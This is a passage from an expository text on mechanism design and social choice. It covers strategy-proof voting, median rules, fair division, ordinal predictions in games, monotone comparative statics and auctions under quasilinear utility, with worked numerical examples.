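Many familiar voting rules violate it. Suppose five people choose among a, b and c by counting first places, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two people put a first, two put b first, and Ann ranks them c, b, a. Outcome a wins the tie. If Ann moves b to the top, b wins by three votes to two, although she still ranks a last. Ann prefers b to a, so she gains by misreporting.

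### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central theorem about strategy-proof voting, in 1973 and 1975. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and each person may have any strict ranking of them. A rule picks one outcome for every combination of rankings. *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Baryshnikov and Root, 2023) states the theorem as follows: a rule is strategy-proof and can produce every outcome if and only if it is dictatorial. A *dictatorial* rule always picks the same person's favourite outcome.

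The requirement that every outcome be possible excludes rules that ignore most of the options. Majority voting between a and b, with c never eligible, is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

The case of two people and three outcomes has a short proof. First, if both people rank the same outcome at the top, it wins. Some combination of rankings makes it win, and by monotonicity it still wins after both people move it to the top and rearrange the rest. Second, if both people prefer a to b, then b can't win. If b did win, then by monotonicity it would still win after both people moved a to first place and b to second, but the first step shows that a would win.

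Here abc means the ranking "a above b above c". When Ann's ranking is abc and Bob's is bac, c can't win because both prefer a to c. We can assume the rule picks a, because if it picks b, the same argument works with Ann and Bob exchanged. The other outcomes in the table follow.

| Ann | Bob | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | bac | a | By assumption |
| abc | bca | a | Both prefer b to c. If b won, Bob with ranking bac would report bca |
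| cab | bca | c | Both prefer c to a. If b won, Ann would put a first and get it |
| cba | bca | c | Monotonicity |
| cba | bac | c | Both prefer b to a. If b won, Bob with ranking bca would report bac |

In the second row, a wins although Bob puts it last, so by monotonicity a wins whenever Ann puts it first, whatever Bob reports. The third row uses this fact. By the same argument, the last row shows that c wins whenever Ann puts it first. Exchanging b and c in the last three rows gives the same result for b, so Ann is a dictator.

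The proof uses no utility function, only comparisons of the form "Ann prefers a to b", so it would not change if we gave everyone utilities and then transformed them in a way that preserved their rankings. Baryshnikov and Root prove the theorem for any number of people and three or more outcomes by a very different method. They turn the combinations of rankings and the set of outcomes into geometric spaces, show that a monotonic rule defines a continuous map from one to the other, and find that the map must behave like a projection onto one person's ranking. They use utility numbers as coordinates at one point, but any numbers that represent the rankings would work.

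### Would richer reports help?

The theorem concerns rankings, but a rule that collects scores instead has to satisfy more incentive constraints. Many utility functions fit the same ranking, and a person with any one of them must have no reason to report another.

Suppose Ann is on a committee that scores each option from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the highest total. The other members' scores add up to 20 for a, 24 for b and 15 for c. Ann's honest scores are 10, 7 and 0, so b beats a by 31 to 30. If she lowers her score for b to 1, a wins by 30 to 25. Her ranking is unchanged, so she has lied only about how much she likes b. She couldn't have told this lie under a rule that collects only rankings.

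Making the rule strategy-proof doesn't help. By the result on intensities, it would then use only the rankings from the scores, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to it.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general theorem that covers any kind of message. It concerns *game forms*, which he describes as games "without utilities attached to outcomes". Each player chooses an action, which may be a ranking, a list of scores or something else, and the actions together determine an outcome. A game form is *straightforward* if every player, whatever her preferences, has an action that is best for her no matter what the others do. The theorem, as Miller (2007) summarises it in *Power in Game Forms*, is that every straightforward game form with three or more outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one player can bring about any possible outcome by her own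 choice of action. The theorem doesn't cover game forms that use chance, and random voting rules offer some further possibilities.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median

If the designer rules out some rankings, the mechanism no longer has to deter lies by people who hold them. This leaves fewer constraints to satisfy, the opposite of what happens when possible reports are added. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) takes this approach to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, whose assumptions it calls too demanding.

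Suppose three people must choose a budget between 0 and 10 million. A person's preference is *single-peaked* if she has one favourite budget, her peak, and likes budgets less the further they move from it on either side. Someone with a peak at 5 prefers 4 to 3, and 6 to 7. She may prefer 3 to 6 or 6 to 3, so the condition doesn't involve distances or utilities. It excludes rankings in which a middle option is worst. If a, b and c lie in that order on a line, nobody has the ranking cab, so the third step of the proof above can't be used.

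The economist Duncan Black pointed out in 1948 that the median peak then has attractive properties. Let the peaks be 2, 5 and 9. The *median rule* asks for the peaks and picks the middle one, 5. Each person can check whether another report would help her:

- The person with a peak at 5 already has her favourite budget.
- The person with a peak at 2 would like a lower budget. Any report up to 5 leaves the median at 5. A report between 5 and 9 becomes the median itself, and a report above 9 makes the median 9. She can only push the budget further above her peak.
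- The person with a peak at 9 would like a higher budget. Any report of 5 or more leaves the median at 5. A report between 2 and 5 becomes the median, and a report below 2 makes it 2. He can only push the budget further below his peak.

None of these checks compares budgets on opposite sides of a peak, so they hold for every single-peaked preference with the given peak. Using the average would not guarantee truthful reporting, because the average is about 5.33 for honest reports and the person with a peak at 9 can raise it to about 5.67 by reporting 10.

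Call a rule *anonymous* if it doesn't matter who submitted which report, and *efficient* if there is never another outcome that everyone prefers to the one it picks. Moulin found all the rules that, like the median, are anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates his theorem: on the domain of all single-peaked preferences, a rule for n people has these three properties if and only if it picks the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed numbers. Writers often call the fixed numbers phantom voters because they act like extra votes.

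With three people there are two phantoms. Placing one at 0 and the other at 10 gives the ordinary median. Placing both at 0 gives the lowest peak, and placing both at 10 gives the highest. If both are at 4, peaks of 2, 5 and 9 give a budget of 4. The budget then moves away from 4 only if all three people want to move it in the same direction, and it moves only as far as the peak closest to 4. This could suit a committee that wants to protect an existing budget.

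Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that dropping efficiency allows n + 1 phantoms. Dropping anonymity as well gives a larger family with $2^n$ parameters, one for each group of people, as long as the rule uses only the peaks. Moulin assumed that people report only their peaks. Weymark shows that this assumption is unnecessary for efficient rules, because any efficient and strategy-proof rule on this domain ignores the rest of the ranking. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports Moulin's result that no group can gain by misreporting together under a strategy-proof rule on this domain, so the median rule also resists collusion.

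Narrowing the domain further allows more rules. Suppose that budgets strictly between 3 and 7 are impossible, say because the money must pay for either a small building or a large one. The designer could choose the median peak or, if it falls in the gap, the nearer end of the gap. With peaks at 2, 4 and 9, the budget would be 3. But a person with a peak at 4 might prefer 7 to 3, and she could get 7 by reporting 6. This can't happen if preferences are *symmetric*, meaning that people always prefer the budget closer to their peak. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, identify the strategy-proof rules for symmetric preferences, which include median rules with jumps of this kind. Economists usually write symmetric preferences as utility equal to minus the distance from the peak, but the extra rules come from the restriction on rankings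 and don't depend on that formula.

Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, shows that anonymous, strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity also exist when preferences are single-crossing but not necessarily single-peaked. In this case, they are median rules whose phantoms are all at the two ends of the scale.

### Dividing goods without money

Dividing goods restricts the domain in a different way, since each person cares only about what she receives. A mechanism can therefore give everyone some choice. In a *serial-quota mechanism*, people pick in a fixed order, and each takes her favourite set from the remaining goods, up to a fixed number of goods. If everyone ranks sets of goods strictly, nobody can gain by picking anything else.

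Babaioff and Manaker Morag ask which other mechanisms are strategy-proof. They consider non-bossy mechanisms that are also *neutral*, meaning that relabelling the goods only relabels the result, and prove that the strategy-proof ones are exactly the serial-quota mechanisms. The theorem holds for any set of strict rankings in which having more goods is never worse, provided that relabelling the goods leaves the set unchanged and the set includes all lexicographic rankings. Lexicographic rankings here compare bundles one good at a time, starting with the best. The mechanism may leave some goods unallocated.

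Earlier results of this kind assumed efficiency, which many serial-quota mechanisms lack. Suppose there are three goods, worth 11, 10 and 10 to Ann and 10, 1 and 1 to Bob. If Ann picks one good and Bob gets the other two, Ann takes the first, which is worth 11 to her, and Bob gets a total value of 2. Both would gain by exchanging bundles, since Ann would then have 20 and Bob 10.

The proof starts with lexicographic rankings. There, strategy-proofness, non-bossiness and neutrality together imply efficiency when the mechanism hands out all the goods, which is enough to show that the mechanism is serial-quota. Monotonicity then extends the result to other rankings. In any combination of rankings, we can replace each person's ranking with a lexicographic one that puts the goods she received at the top. This can only raise her bundle in her ranking, so the allocation stays the same, and each person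 must receive the same number of goods as in the lexicographic case. Further steps show that the first person always gets her favourite set of that size, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after her. Babaioff and Manaker Morag handle unallocated goods by adding an imaginary person who receives them.

The result on intensities extends the theorem to mechanisms that collect numerical valuations. If valuations have no ties, a strategy-proof and non-bossy mechanism depends only on the rankings those valuations imply. The theorem therefore applies as if the mechanism collected only rankings, and asking for numbers adds no mechanisms to the theorem's list.

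This matters for fairness. A common standard is the *maximin share*: the most value a person could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then receiving the worst bundle. For n people and m goods, with m at least n + 2, Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that no strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral mechanism can guarantee everyone more than a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\left\lfloor (m-n+2)/2 \right\rfloor}$$

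of her maximin share, where the brackets mean rounding down. They assume additive valuations, with one term for each good. With five people and 1,000 goods, the fraction is 1/498.

Under the best serial-quota mechanism for this standard, the first four people pick one good each and the fifth gets the other 996. Suppose the fourth person considers three goods extremely valuable and the other 997 about equally good, and the first three people take those three. She then gets one ordinary good. If she had divided all the goods into five bundles herself, she could have made each valuable good its own bundle and split the rest into bundles of 498 and 499. Giving the early pickers larger quotas doesn't help, because they might then take every good that the last person values.

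Algorithms that assume honest reports do far better. One that Babaioff and Manaker Morag describe guarantees everyone half of her maximin share, and the best known guarantee is slightly above three quarters. The gap is as large for another standard, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle once one suitable good is removed from it. Taking turns picking one good at a time meets this standard and uses all the goods, but it isn't strategy-proof, since a person may do better to delay picking a good she loves if nobody else wants it. A mechanism that meets the standard and satisfies the three conditions can hand out at most n + 1 goods among n people, so with five people and 1,000 goods, it would throw away at least 994.

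The theorem for valuations shows that, under these conditions, such unfair results come from the incentive constraints rather than from rankings leaving out intensities. A designer could ask for every valuation in full and still do no better. Allowing ties doesn't make the guarantees possible either, because a guarantee for all valuations has to hold for those without ties.

Other mechanisms may be possible without these conditions. Non-bossiness simplifies proofs, but economists have criticised it as a requirement in its own right. Amanatidis and colleagues found in 2017 that when two people must divide all the goods, dropping neutrality allows many more strategy-proof mechanisms, though these are also unfair. Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open what is possible for larger groups when a mechanism may be bossy or treat the goods differently.

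## Which predictions about play in a game depend only on rankings?

A designer can easily predict that people will tell the truth under a strategy-proof mechanism. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, few voting rules are strategy-proof when people may have any ranking. A designer who uses another rule has to predict how people will play the game it creates. Some predictions depend only on how the players rank the outcomes, but others also depend on their attitudes to risk, because a player who doesn't know what the others will do is in effect choosing between lotteries.

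### Pure and mixed equilibria

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which nobody would get a better outcome by switching alone. One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a better outcome whatever the others do. Both definitions only compare definite outcomes, so they depend only on rankings. If games are distinguished only by rankings, there are just 78 different games with two players, two actions each and no ties, according to a 1976 count by Rapoport, Gordon and Guyer that Bárány, Lee and Shubik (1992) cite in *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*.

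Suppose Ann and Bob each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Matching on A is worth 2 to each of them, matching on B is worth 1, and failing to match is worth 0. There are two pure equilibria, one in which both choose A and one in which both choose B. There is also a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both choose at random. Ann is willing to randomize only if A and B give her the same average payoff. If Bob plays A with probability p, then A gives her 2p on average and B gives her 1 − p, so p must be 1/3. The same calculation for Bob shows that Ann also plays A with probability 1/3.

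If the 2 is raised to 4, everyone still ranks the outcomes in the same order, and the pure equilibria stay the same. But the condition for Ann's indifference becomes 4p = 1 − p, so p falls to 1/5. The chance that they match on A falls from 1/9 to 1/25, although both now value that outcome more. It falls because the probability that Bob plays A has to keep Ann indifferent. When a match on A is worth more to her, he must play A less often, or she would choose A for certain.

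If matching on A is worth x, each player chooses A with probability 1/(1 + x). The rankings require only that x be greater than 1, so they imply only that this probability is less than one half.

The mixed equilibrium depends only on how the players rank lotteries, so one could call it ordinal in a wider sense. In *Ordinality in non cooperative games*, Mertens (2004) gives a highly abstract definition of ordinality for games, finds a simple equivalent, and uses it to check which published solution concepts are ordinal. The coordination game shows that mixed equilibrium isn't ordinal in the narrower sense, which concerns rankings of definite outcomes.

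### Ruling out actions from rankings alone

Equilibrium requires players to anticipate one another correctly. A more cautious observer might only rule out actions that no sensible player would take. Suppose Ann has three actions and gets these utilities, depending on whether Bob plays Left or Right:

| Ann's action | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |
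| Down | 0 | 9 |

Middle is never her best choice. Tossing a coin between Up and Down gives her 4.5 on average whatever Bob does, so for any belief about Bob, at least one of the two is better than Middle. But if we replace the utilities with their square roots, 9 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 2. The coin toss is then worth only 1.5, and Middle is best if she thinks Left and Right equally likely. An observer who knows only her ranking of the outcomes can't rule Middle out.

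The economist Tilman Börgers worked out which actions such an observer can rule out in *Pure Strategy Dominance* (1993). One action *weakly dominates* another on a set of Bob's actions if it is at least as good for Ann against every action in the set and better against at least one. An action of Ann's is *Börgers-dominated* if, for every non-empty set of Bob's actions, another of her actions weakly dominates it on that set. The dominating action can differ from set to set, but it can't be a mixture of actions. Guarino and Ziegler restate this definition in *Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance* (2022).

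In the next example, the numbers only indicate the order of the outcomes:

| Ann's action | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 2 |

If Ann thinks Left is possible, X is better for her than Y. If she is certain of Right, X and Y tie, but Z is better than both. Y is therefore never her best choice, whatever her attitude to risk, even though neither X nor Z strictly dominates it. If no outcomes in the same column tie, Börgers's condition reduces to strict dominance by a single action.

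A Börgers-dominated action can never be best. Whatever Ann believes about Bob's play, some other action is at least as good for her against every action of Bob's to which she gives positive probability, and better against at least one of them. That other action therefore has higher expected utility, whichever numbers represent her ranking.

The converse also holds. Suppose that on some set of Bob's actions, nothing weakly dominates Ann's action. Every alternative that leads to different outcomes on the set must then be worse against at least one action in it. Now give Ann utilities so averse to risk that any step down from an outcome lowers her utility by far more than any step up from it could raise it. A mixture of alternatives puts a sizeable probability on at least one of them, and against some action in the set, the loss from that alternative outweighs all the possible gains. No mixture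 can therefore dominate her action on the set. By a standard result about dominance, she then has a belief that makes the action best, as Middle was with the square-root utilities.

If the players know each other's rankings, Bob can ignore Ann's Börgers-dominated actions. This may make some of his own actions Börgers-dominated, so Ann can ignore those, and so on. Bonanno and Tsakas (2018), in *Common belief of weak-dominance rationality in strategic-form games*, show that the actions that survive this repeated deletion are exactly those that can be played when everyone is rational, believes that everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Players in their model have beliefs about which actions are possible but don't assign probabilities to them.

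Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, extends Börgers's idea to games that unfold over time, in which players draw conclusions about each other from past moves. When players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and have no relevant ties, the rankings alone lead to a single outcome, the one found by working backwards from the end of the game.

Voting on a series of proposals is an example where the prediction depends only on rankings, not on how strongly anyone feels. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol vote one after another in public. They choose by majority between a and b, and then between the winner and c. From best to worst, Ann's ranking is abc, Bob's is bca and Carol's is cab. If a wins the first vote, Bob and Carol will choose c over it. If b wins, Ann and Bob will choose it over c. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is c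 or b. Ann and Bob both prefer b, so they vote for it in the first vote, even though Ann's favourite is a.

### How attitudes to risk change the prediction

If an observer knows the players' expected utilities, the usual counterpart to Börgers's procedure is *rationalisability*. The observer deletes every action that is not a best response to any probabilistic belief about the other players' actions, then repeats this with the actions that remain. In *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, Weinstein (2016) keeps the players' rankings of outcomes fixed and varies their attitudes to risk. He shows that the set of rationalisable actions always grows when players become more risk-averse and shrinks when they become more risk-loving.

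Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, set out a short proof that they trace largely to Weinstein and to Battigalli and colleagues. Let u(y, s) be Ann's utility when she plays y and Bob plays s. Making her more risk-averse means applying an increasing concave function φ to her utilities. Suppose that after this change, a mixture that plays each y with probability p(y) strictly dominates her action x. Then, for every s,

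$$\varphi\Big(\sum_y p(y)\,u(y,s)\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_y p(y)\,\varphi(u(y,s))\;>\;\varphi(u(x,s)).$$

The first inequality holds because a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values. The second holds because we assumed that the mixture dominates x after the change. Since φ is increasing, the mixture's original average also exceeds u(x, s), so the mixture already dominated x before the change. Greater risk aversion therefore never eliminates an action that was previously undominated. An action is not best under any belief exactly when some action or mixture strictly dominates it, so the same argument works at each round of deletion.

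Curello and colleagues also prove that concavity is necessary. For any increasing transformation that isn't concave, they construct a choice among three actions in which the transformation eliminates one. For example, squaring the payoffs eliminates the third action when the three actions give (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) against Left and Right. A coin toss between the first two originally gives 1 on average, the same as the third, but squaring raises that average to 2 and leaves the third action's payoff at 1.

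When only single actions can dominate, any strictly increasing transformation of Ann's utility, concave or not, leaves the set of undominated actions unchanged. This holds even if we use a different transformation for each of Bob's actions. The set therefore depends only on how Ann ranks her own actions against each of Bob's, which is less information than her full ranking of outcomes.

The rankings also bound the set of rationalisable actions. As players become extremely risk-averse, the set grows to include every action that survives repeated deletion of Börgers-dominated actions. As they become extremely risk-loving, it shrinks to the actions that survive when each player must be certain what the others will do. In the game with Up, Middle and Down, whether Middle is rationalisable depends on Ann's attitude to risk, but Up and Down always are, because each is best against one of Bob's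 actions.

Guarino and Ziegler point out that extreme risk aversion isn't quite the same as caring only about the worst case. Suppose Ann has three actions, with payoffs (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2) against Left and Right. If she looks only at the worst outcome she considers possible, she picks the first action when she is certain of Left and the third otherwise, so she never picks the second. But a very risk-averse Ann can pick the second if she thinks Left is likely enough, because she still weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

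### When best choices rise with a parameter

Many predictions concern the direction of a change rather than a particular action. For example, an economist may want to know whether a firm will produce more when its costs fall, or whether a bidder with better news will bid more. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives conditions, stated only in terms of rankings, under which such predictions hold.

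Let V(x; s) be the utility of choosing x when some parameter is s. The family of rankings satisfies *single crossing* if, for every higher choice x″ > x′ and every higher parameter s″ > s′,

$$V(x'';s')\ge V(x';s')\;\Rightarrow\;V(x'';s'')\ge V(x';s''),$$

and the same holds with strict inequalities. So if someone prefers the higher choice at a low parameter, she still prefers it when the parameter rises. The name comes from the graph of V(x″; s) − V(x′; s), which crosses zero at most once as s increases, from below. The parameter can also be a person's type, as in selling problems, where the condition takes the form of indifference curves that meet at most once.

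*Increasing differences* is the corresponding cardinal condition. It requires V(x″; s) − V(x′; s) to rise with s, whereas single crossing only requires the difference to stay positive once it is positive. Suppose a firm can launch a product on a small or a large scale. Without an export licence, its profit is 0 from a small launch and 9 from a large one. With the licence, the profits are 81 and 100. The gain from the large launch rises from 9 to 19, so profit has increasing differences. If the firm's utility is the square root of its profit, the gain falls from 3 to 1, and increasing differences fail. Single crossing holds for both profit and utility, because the large launch is better with or without the licence.

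To prove that best choices rise under single crossing, let x′ be a best choice at s′ and x″ a best choice at a higher parameter s″, and suppose that x′ is greater than x″.

- Because x′ is best at s′, it is at least as good there as x″. By single crossing, x′ is also at least as good as x″ at s″, so x′ is a best choice at s″ too.
- If x′ were strictly better than x″ at s′, it would be strictly better at s″ as well, which is impossible because x″ is best there. So x″ is a best choice at s′ too.

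Therefore, only a tie can make the best choice seem to fall as the parameter rises. If each parameter has a single best choice, that choice never falls. Single crossing is also necessary if the prediction must hold for every set of available choices, since a set might contain only the two choices for which the condition fails.

Choices with several components need a second condition. Suppose that a firm decides on both advertising and staff, and that the parameter favours more staff. If staff and advertising are substitutes, the firm may respond by cutting its advertising. For two choices x and y, let x ∨ y take the larger amount of each component and x ∧ y the smaller. The utility function f is *supermodular* if

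$$f(x\vee y)-f(y)\;\ge\;f(x)-f(x\wedge y),$$

which means that raising some components helps at least as much when the others are high as when they are low. Milgrom and Shannon's ordinal version is *quasi-supermodularity*, which requires only that f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ y) imply f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(y), and likewise with strict inequalities. If extra advertising alone or extra staff alone is worth 3, both are worth 4 and neither is worth 0, then f is not supermodular, because advertising adds 3 without the staff and only 1 with them. But it is quasi-supermodular, because advertising helps in both cases. Changing the 4 to 10 keeps the ranking and makes f supermodular.

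With both conditions, the proof has one more step. Let x′ be best at s′ and x″ best at s″. Then x′ is at least as good as x′ ∧ x″ at s′. By quasi-supermodularity, x′ ∨ x″ is at least as good as x″ at s′, and by single crossing this remains true at s″. So x′ ∨ x″, which is at least as large as x′ in every component, is a best choice at s″. The same argument with strict inequalities shows that x′ ∧ x″ is a best choice at s′.

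In *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (2025), Amir and Rietzke show that comparing only two problems, such as a monopolist's and a social planner's, doesn't require quasi-supermodularity. They place a third problem between the two, and single crossing remains central.

In a game, the parameter can be the other players' actions. If everyone's best choice rises with the others' actions, there is a pure equilibrium, and with finitely many actions a simple procedure finds one. Everyone starts at the lowest action and repeatedly moves to her lowest best response. An increase by one player never leads another to lower her action, so actions only go up. The process must therefore stop, and everyone is then choosing a best response. Ann and Bob's coordination game satisfies the condition if A counts as higher than B. The procedure stops at once with both playing B, and starting from the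 highest action gives the equilibrium in which both play A. Neither result changes when the 2 becomes a 4.

### Single crossing under uncertainty

A player who doesn't know the state of the world has to average her utility over the possible states. Single crossing can hold in every state but fail for the average. One example is the firm with the export licence, if it has to choose the scale of its launch before it knows whether demand will be strong or weak. Its utility is again the square root of profit, and the licence makes no difference when demand is weak.

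| Demand | Licence | Profit, small launch | Profit, large launch | Utility gain from the large launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Strong | Yes | 81 | 100 | 1 |
| Weak | No | 9 | 1 | −2 |
| Weak | Yes | 9 | 1 | −2 |

With or without the licence, the firm would choose the large launch if it knew that demand was strong and the small one if it knew that demand was weak. Single crossing holds in both states. But if the states are equally likely, the average gain from the large launch is 0.5 without the licence and −0.5 with it, so getting the licence makes the firm switch from the large launch to the small one.

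A firm that cared only about average profit would not switch, since its gain from the large launch would be 0.5 without the licence and 5.5 with it. Averaging preserves increasing differences because an average of rising functions also rises. However, Quah and Strulovici (2012) point out in *Aggregating the single crossing property* that applying a utility function to money usually removes increasing differences unless the function is linear.

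Quah and Strulovici found the exact condition under which single crossing survives. Let f(s) and g(s) be the gains from the higher choice in two states, and suppose both satisfy single crossing. They have *signed-ratio monotonicity* if, whenever g(s′) < 0 < f(s′) and s″ > s′,

$$-\frac{g(s')}{f(s')}\;\ge\;-\frac{g(s'')}{f(s'')},$$

and the same holds with f and g exchanged. In other words, the loss in the bad state must not grow relative to the gain in the good state as the parameter rises. Every weighted sum of f and g with non-negative weights satisfies single crossing if and only if this condition holds. With more than two states, it must hold for every pair.

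The condition is necessary because if f has weight α = −g(s′)/f(s′), then αf + g is zero at s′, so single crossing requires it to be at least zero at s″. Rearranging gives the inequality. In the example, the ratio is 2/3 without the licence and 2 with it, so the condition fails. The firm switches to the small launch whenever the odds of strong demand are between these two numbers, or equivalently when the probability is between 40% and 67%.

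The condition is weaker than increasing differences. The functions s² + 1 and s³ satisfy it, although s² + 1 falls and then rises. But the condition depends on the relative sizes of utility gains, so it isn't ordinal. Taking square roots of profits, for example, can change the ratio. So a prediction that needs only rankings when the state is known may need information about risk attitudes when the state is unknown.

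For some problems, general assumptions about risk are enough. Quah and Strulovici study a monopolist that chooses output before knowing demand. They show that a fall in marginal cost raises its output under two assumptions. The first is that the monopolist becomes more willing to take a given gamble as it gets richer. The second is that when demand is stronger, the price is higher and falls proportionally less as output rises. The lower cost benefits the monopolist whatever demand turns out to be, whereas the licence helps only when demand is strong.

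Bidders in an auction face the same difficulty because they don't know what the others have learned about the object. An earlier theorem by Reny and Zamir gave conditions under which a first-price auction has an equilibrium where better news leads to higher bids. Loosely speaking, the difference in payoff between a high and a low bid had to shrink in absolute terms as the news improved. In an earlier version of their paper, Quah and Strulovici show that it only has to shrink in relative terms.

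## What does assuming that utility is linear in money buy, and what survives without it?

Most of auction theory assumes that utility equals value minus payment. Economists call preferences that fit this formula *quasilinear*, and one can state this restriction in terms of rankings alone.

### Parallel indifference curves

Suppose Ann can rent a flat in the centre, a flat in the suburbs or neither. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, describe preferences like hers by *indifference vectors*. Each vector lists a payment for every alternative, and she finds all the alternatives equally good at those payments. If she is indifferent between paying 900 for the centre, paying 600 for the suburbs and paying 0 for neither, then (900, 600, 0) is one of her indifference vectors. Her preference is quasilinear if all her indifference vectors are parallel.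 The vector in which she pays 100 and rents neither flat must then be (1,000, 700, 100), so she would pay up to 300 more for the centre than for the suburbs, however much she has already paid.

The formulas v − p (value minus payment) and −e^(p − v) represent the same ranking, but only the first is linear in money. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) point out in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* that designers need the utility curves for different alternatives to be parallel but not necessarily straight.

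If a seller can offer a buyer a chance q of getting an object, the standard formula for her utility is θq − t, where t is the payment and θ is what she would pay to get the object for certain. This formula also assumes that she is risk-neutral, since she would pay exactly half as much for a half chance. Her indifference curves are then parallel straight lines, whereas those of the buyer with the exponential equation were straight but not parallel.

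### How the allocation determines the payments

Suppose a seller asks a buyer for θ and gives her a chance q(θ) for a payment t(θ). A buyer with valuation θ must not gain by imitating one with valuation θ′, or the other way round:

$$\theta q(\theta)-t(\theta)\ge\theta q(\theta')-t(\theta'),\qquad \theta' q(\theta')-t(\theta')\ge\theta' q(\theta)-t(\theta).$$

When we add these inequalities, the payments cancel and leave

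$$(\theta-\theta')\,\big(q(\theta)-q(\theta')\big)\ge 0.$$

So a buyer with a higher valuation must get at least as high a chance.

Now let U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ) be the buyer's payoff from telling the truth. If she imitates θ′, she gets the same bundle as that buyer but values the chance differently, so her payoff is U(θ′) + (θ − θ′)q(θ′). Neither buyer gains by imitating the other, so for θ > θ′

$$(\theta-\theta')\,q(\theta')\;\le\;U(\theta)-U(\theta')\;\le\;(\theta-\theta')\,q(\theta).$$

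For two valuations close together, the bounds almost coincide, except where q jumps. The payoff therefore rises at the rate q, and adding up many small steps from 0 gives

$$U(\theta)=U(0)+\int_0^\theta q(s)\,ds,\qquad t(\theta)=\theta q(\theta)-\int_0^\theta q(s)\,ds-U(0).$$

Once the seller has chosen the chances, only the constant U(0) remains free. Myerson (1981) proved this in *Optimal Auction Design* for any number of bidders, where q is a bidder's chance of winning averaged over the others' valuations. Conversely, if q never falls as a bidder's valuation rises and the payments follow the formula, no bidder gains on average by lying.

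This leads to *revenue equivalence*. Two auctions raise the same average revenue if the same bidder always wins the object in both and a bidder with the lowest possible valuation gets the same payoff in both. For example, suppose there are two bidders whose valuations are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each bidder does best by bidding her valuation. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, and in equilibrium each bidder bids half her valuation. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 wins 80% of the time in either auction. When she wins, she pays 0.4 on average in the second-price auction and exactly 0.4 in the first-price auction. The seller's average revenue is 1/3 in both.

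Besides linearity in money, this result requires the value of an outcome to vary smoothly with the buyer's type. *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence* (Carbajal and Ely, 2012) gives an example where it doesn't. A buyer of type θ gains θ per unit of a good up to θ units, and loses θ per unit beyond that. The seller wants to give each type θ units. He can give the units away, since everyone then asks for the amount she wants, but he can also charge θ²/2. A buyer with θ = 0.6 then gets 0.6 units for 0.18. Asking for 0.5 units would save her 0.055 in payment but lose her 0.06 in value, and asking for more than 0.6 would cost more and reduce her value. Type 0 gets nothing and pays nothing under both schemes, but the first raises no revenue and the second raises 1/6 on average if types are uniform between 0 and 1. The integral formula fails because every type ends up at the kink in her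 valuation. Carbajal and Ely use the same approach to study buyers who dislike losses more than they like gains, whose valuations also have kinks.

### Virtual values

The payment formula lets a seller find the most profitable mechanism without considering payments at all. Let F(θ) be the probability that a buyer's valuation is at most θ, and f its density. Averaging t(θ) over all buyers and changing the order of integration gives

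$$\mathbb{E}[t(\theta)]=\int q(\theta)\left[\theta-\frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}\right]f(\theta)\,d\theta-U(0).$$

Economists call the expression in square brackets the *virtual value*. The seller can earn θ from each buyer with valuation θ by selling to them, but must then charge less to everyone with a higher valuation, who make up a share 1 − F(θ) of all buyers. The fraction measures this loss. Myerson's result, as summarized in a University of Tokyo (2023) lecture, is that a mechanism's average revenue equals the average virtual value of the buyer who gets the object. The result assumes that buyers with the lowest valuation get a payoff of zero.

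If valuations θ are uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, which is positive when θ is above 1/2. The seller should therefore sell for certain to everyone with a valuation above 1/2 and to nobody else. A price of 1/2 achieves this. Half the buyers accept it, so the average revenue per buyer is 1/4. Selling lottery tickets wouldn't help, because each buyer's chance of getting the good is multiplied by their virtual value, so the best chance is 1 when that value is positive and 0 when it is negative.

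With two such bidders, the best auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2. It raises 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without the minimum. When bidders' valuations have different distributions, Myerson's optimal auction may not sell to the bidder with the highest valuation. Suppose Ann's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 2. At valuation θ, Ann's virtual value is 2θ − 1 and Bob's is 2θ − 2. If Ann's valuation is 0.8 and Bob's is 1.2, her virtual value is 0.6 and his is 0.4, so she gets the object. Favouring Ann makes Bob pay more when his valuation is high.

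These valuations are ordinal facts, like the neighbours' valuations of their project. Quasilinearity and risk neutrality let a single number describe a bidder's entire ranking of combinations of payment and chance of winning.

### Cyclic monotonicity

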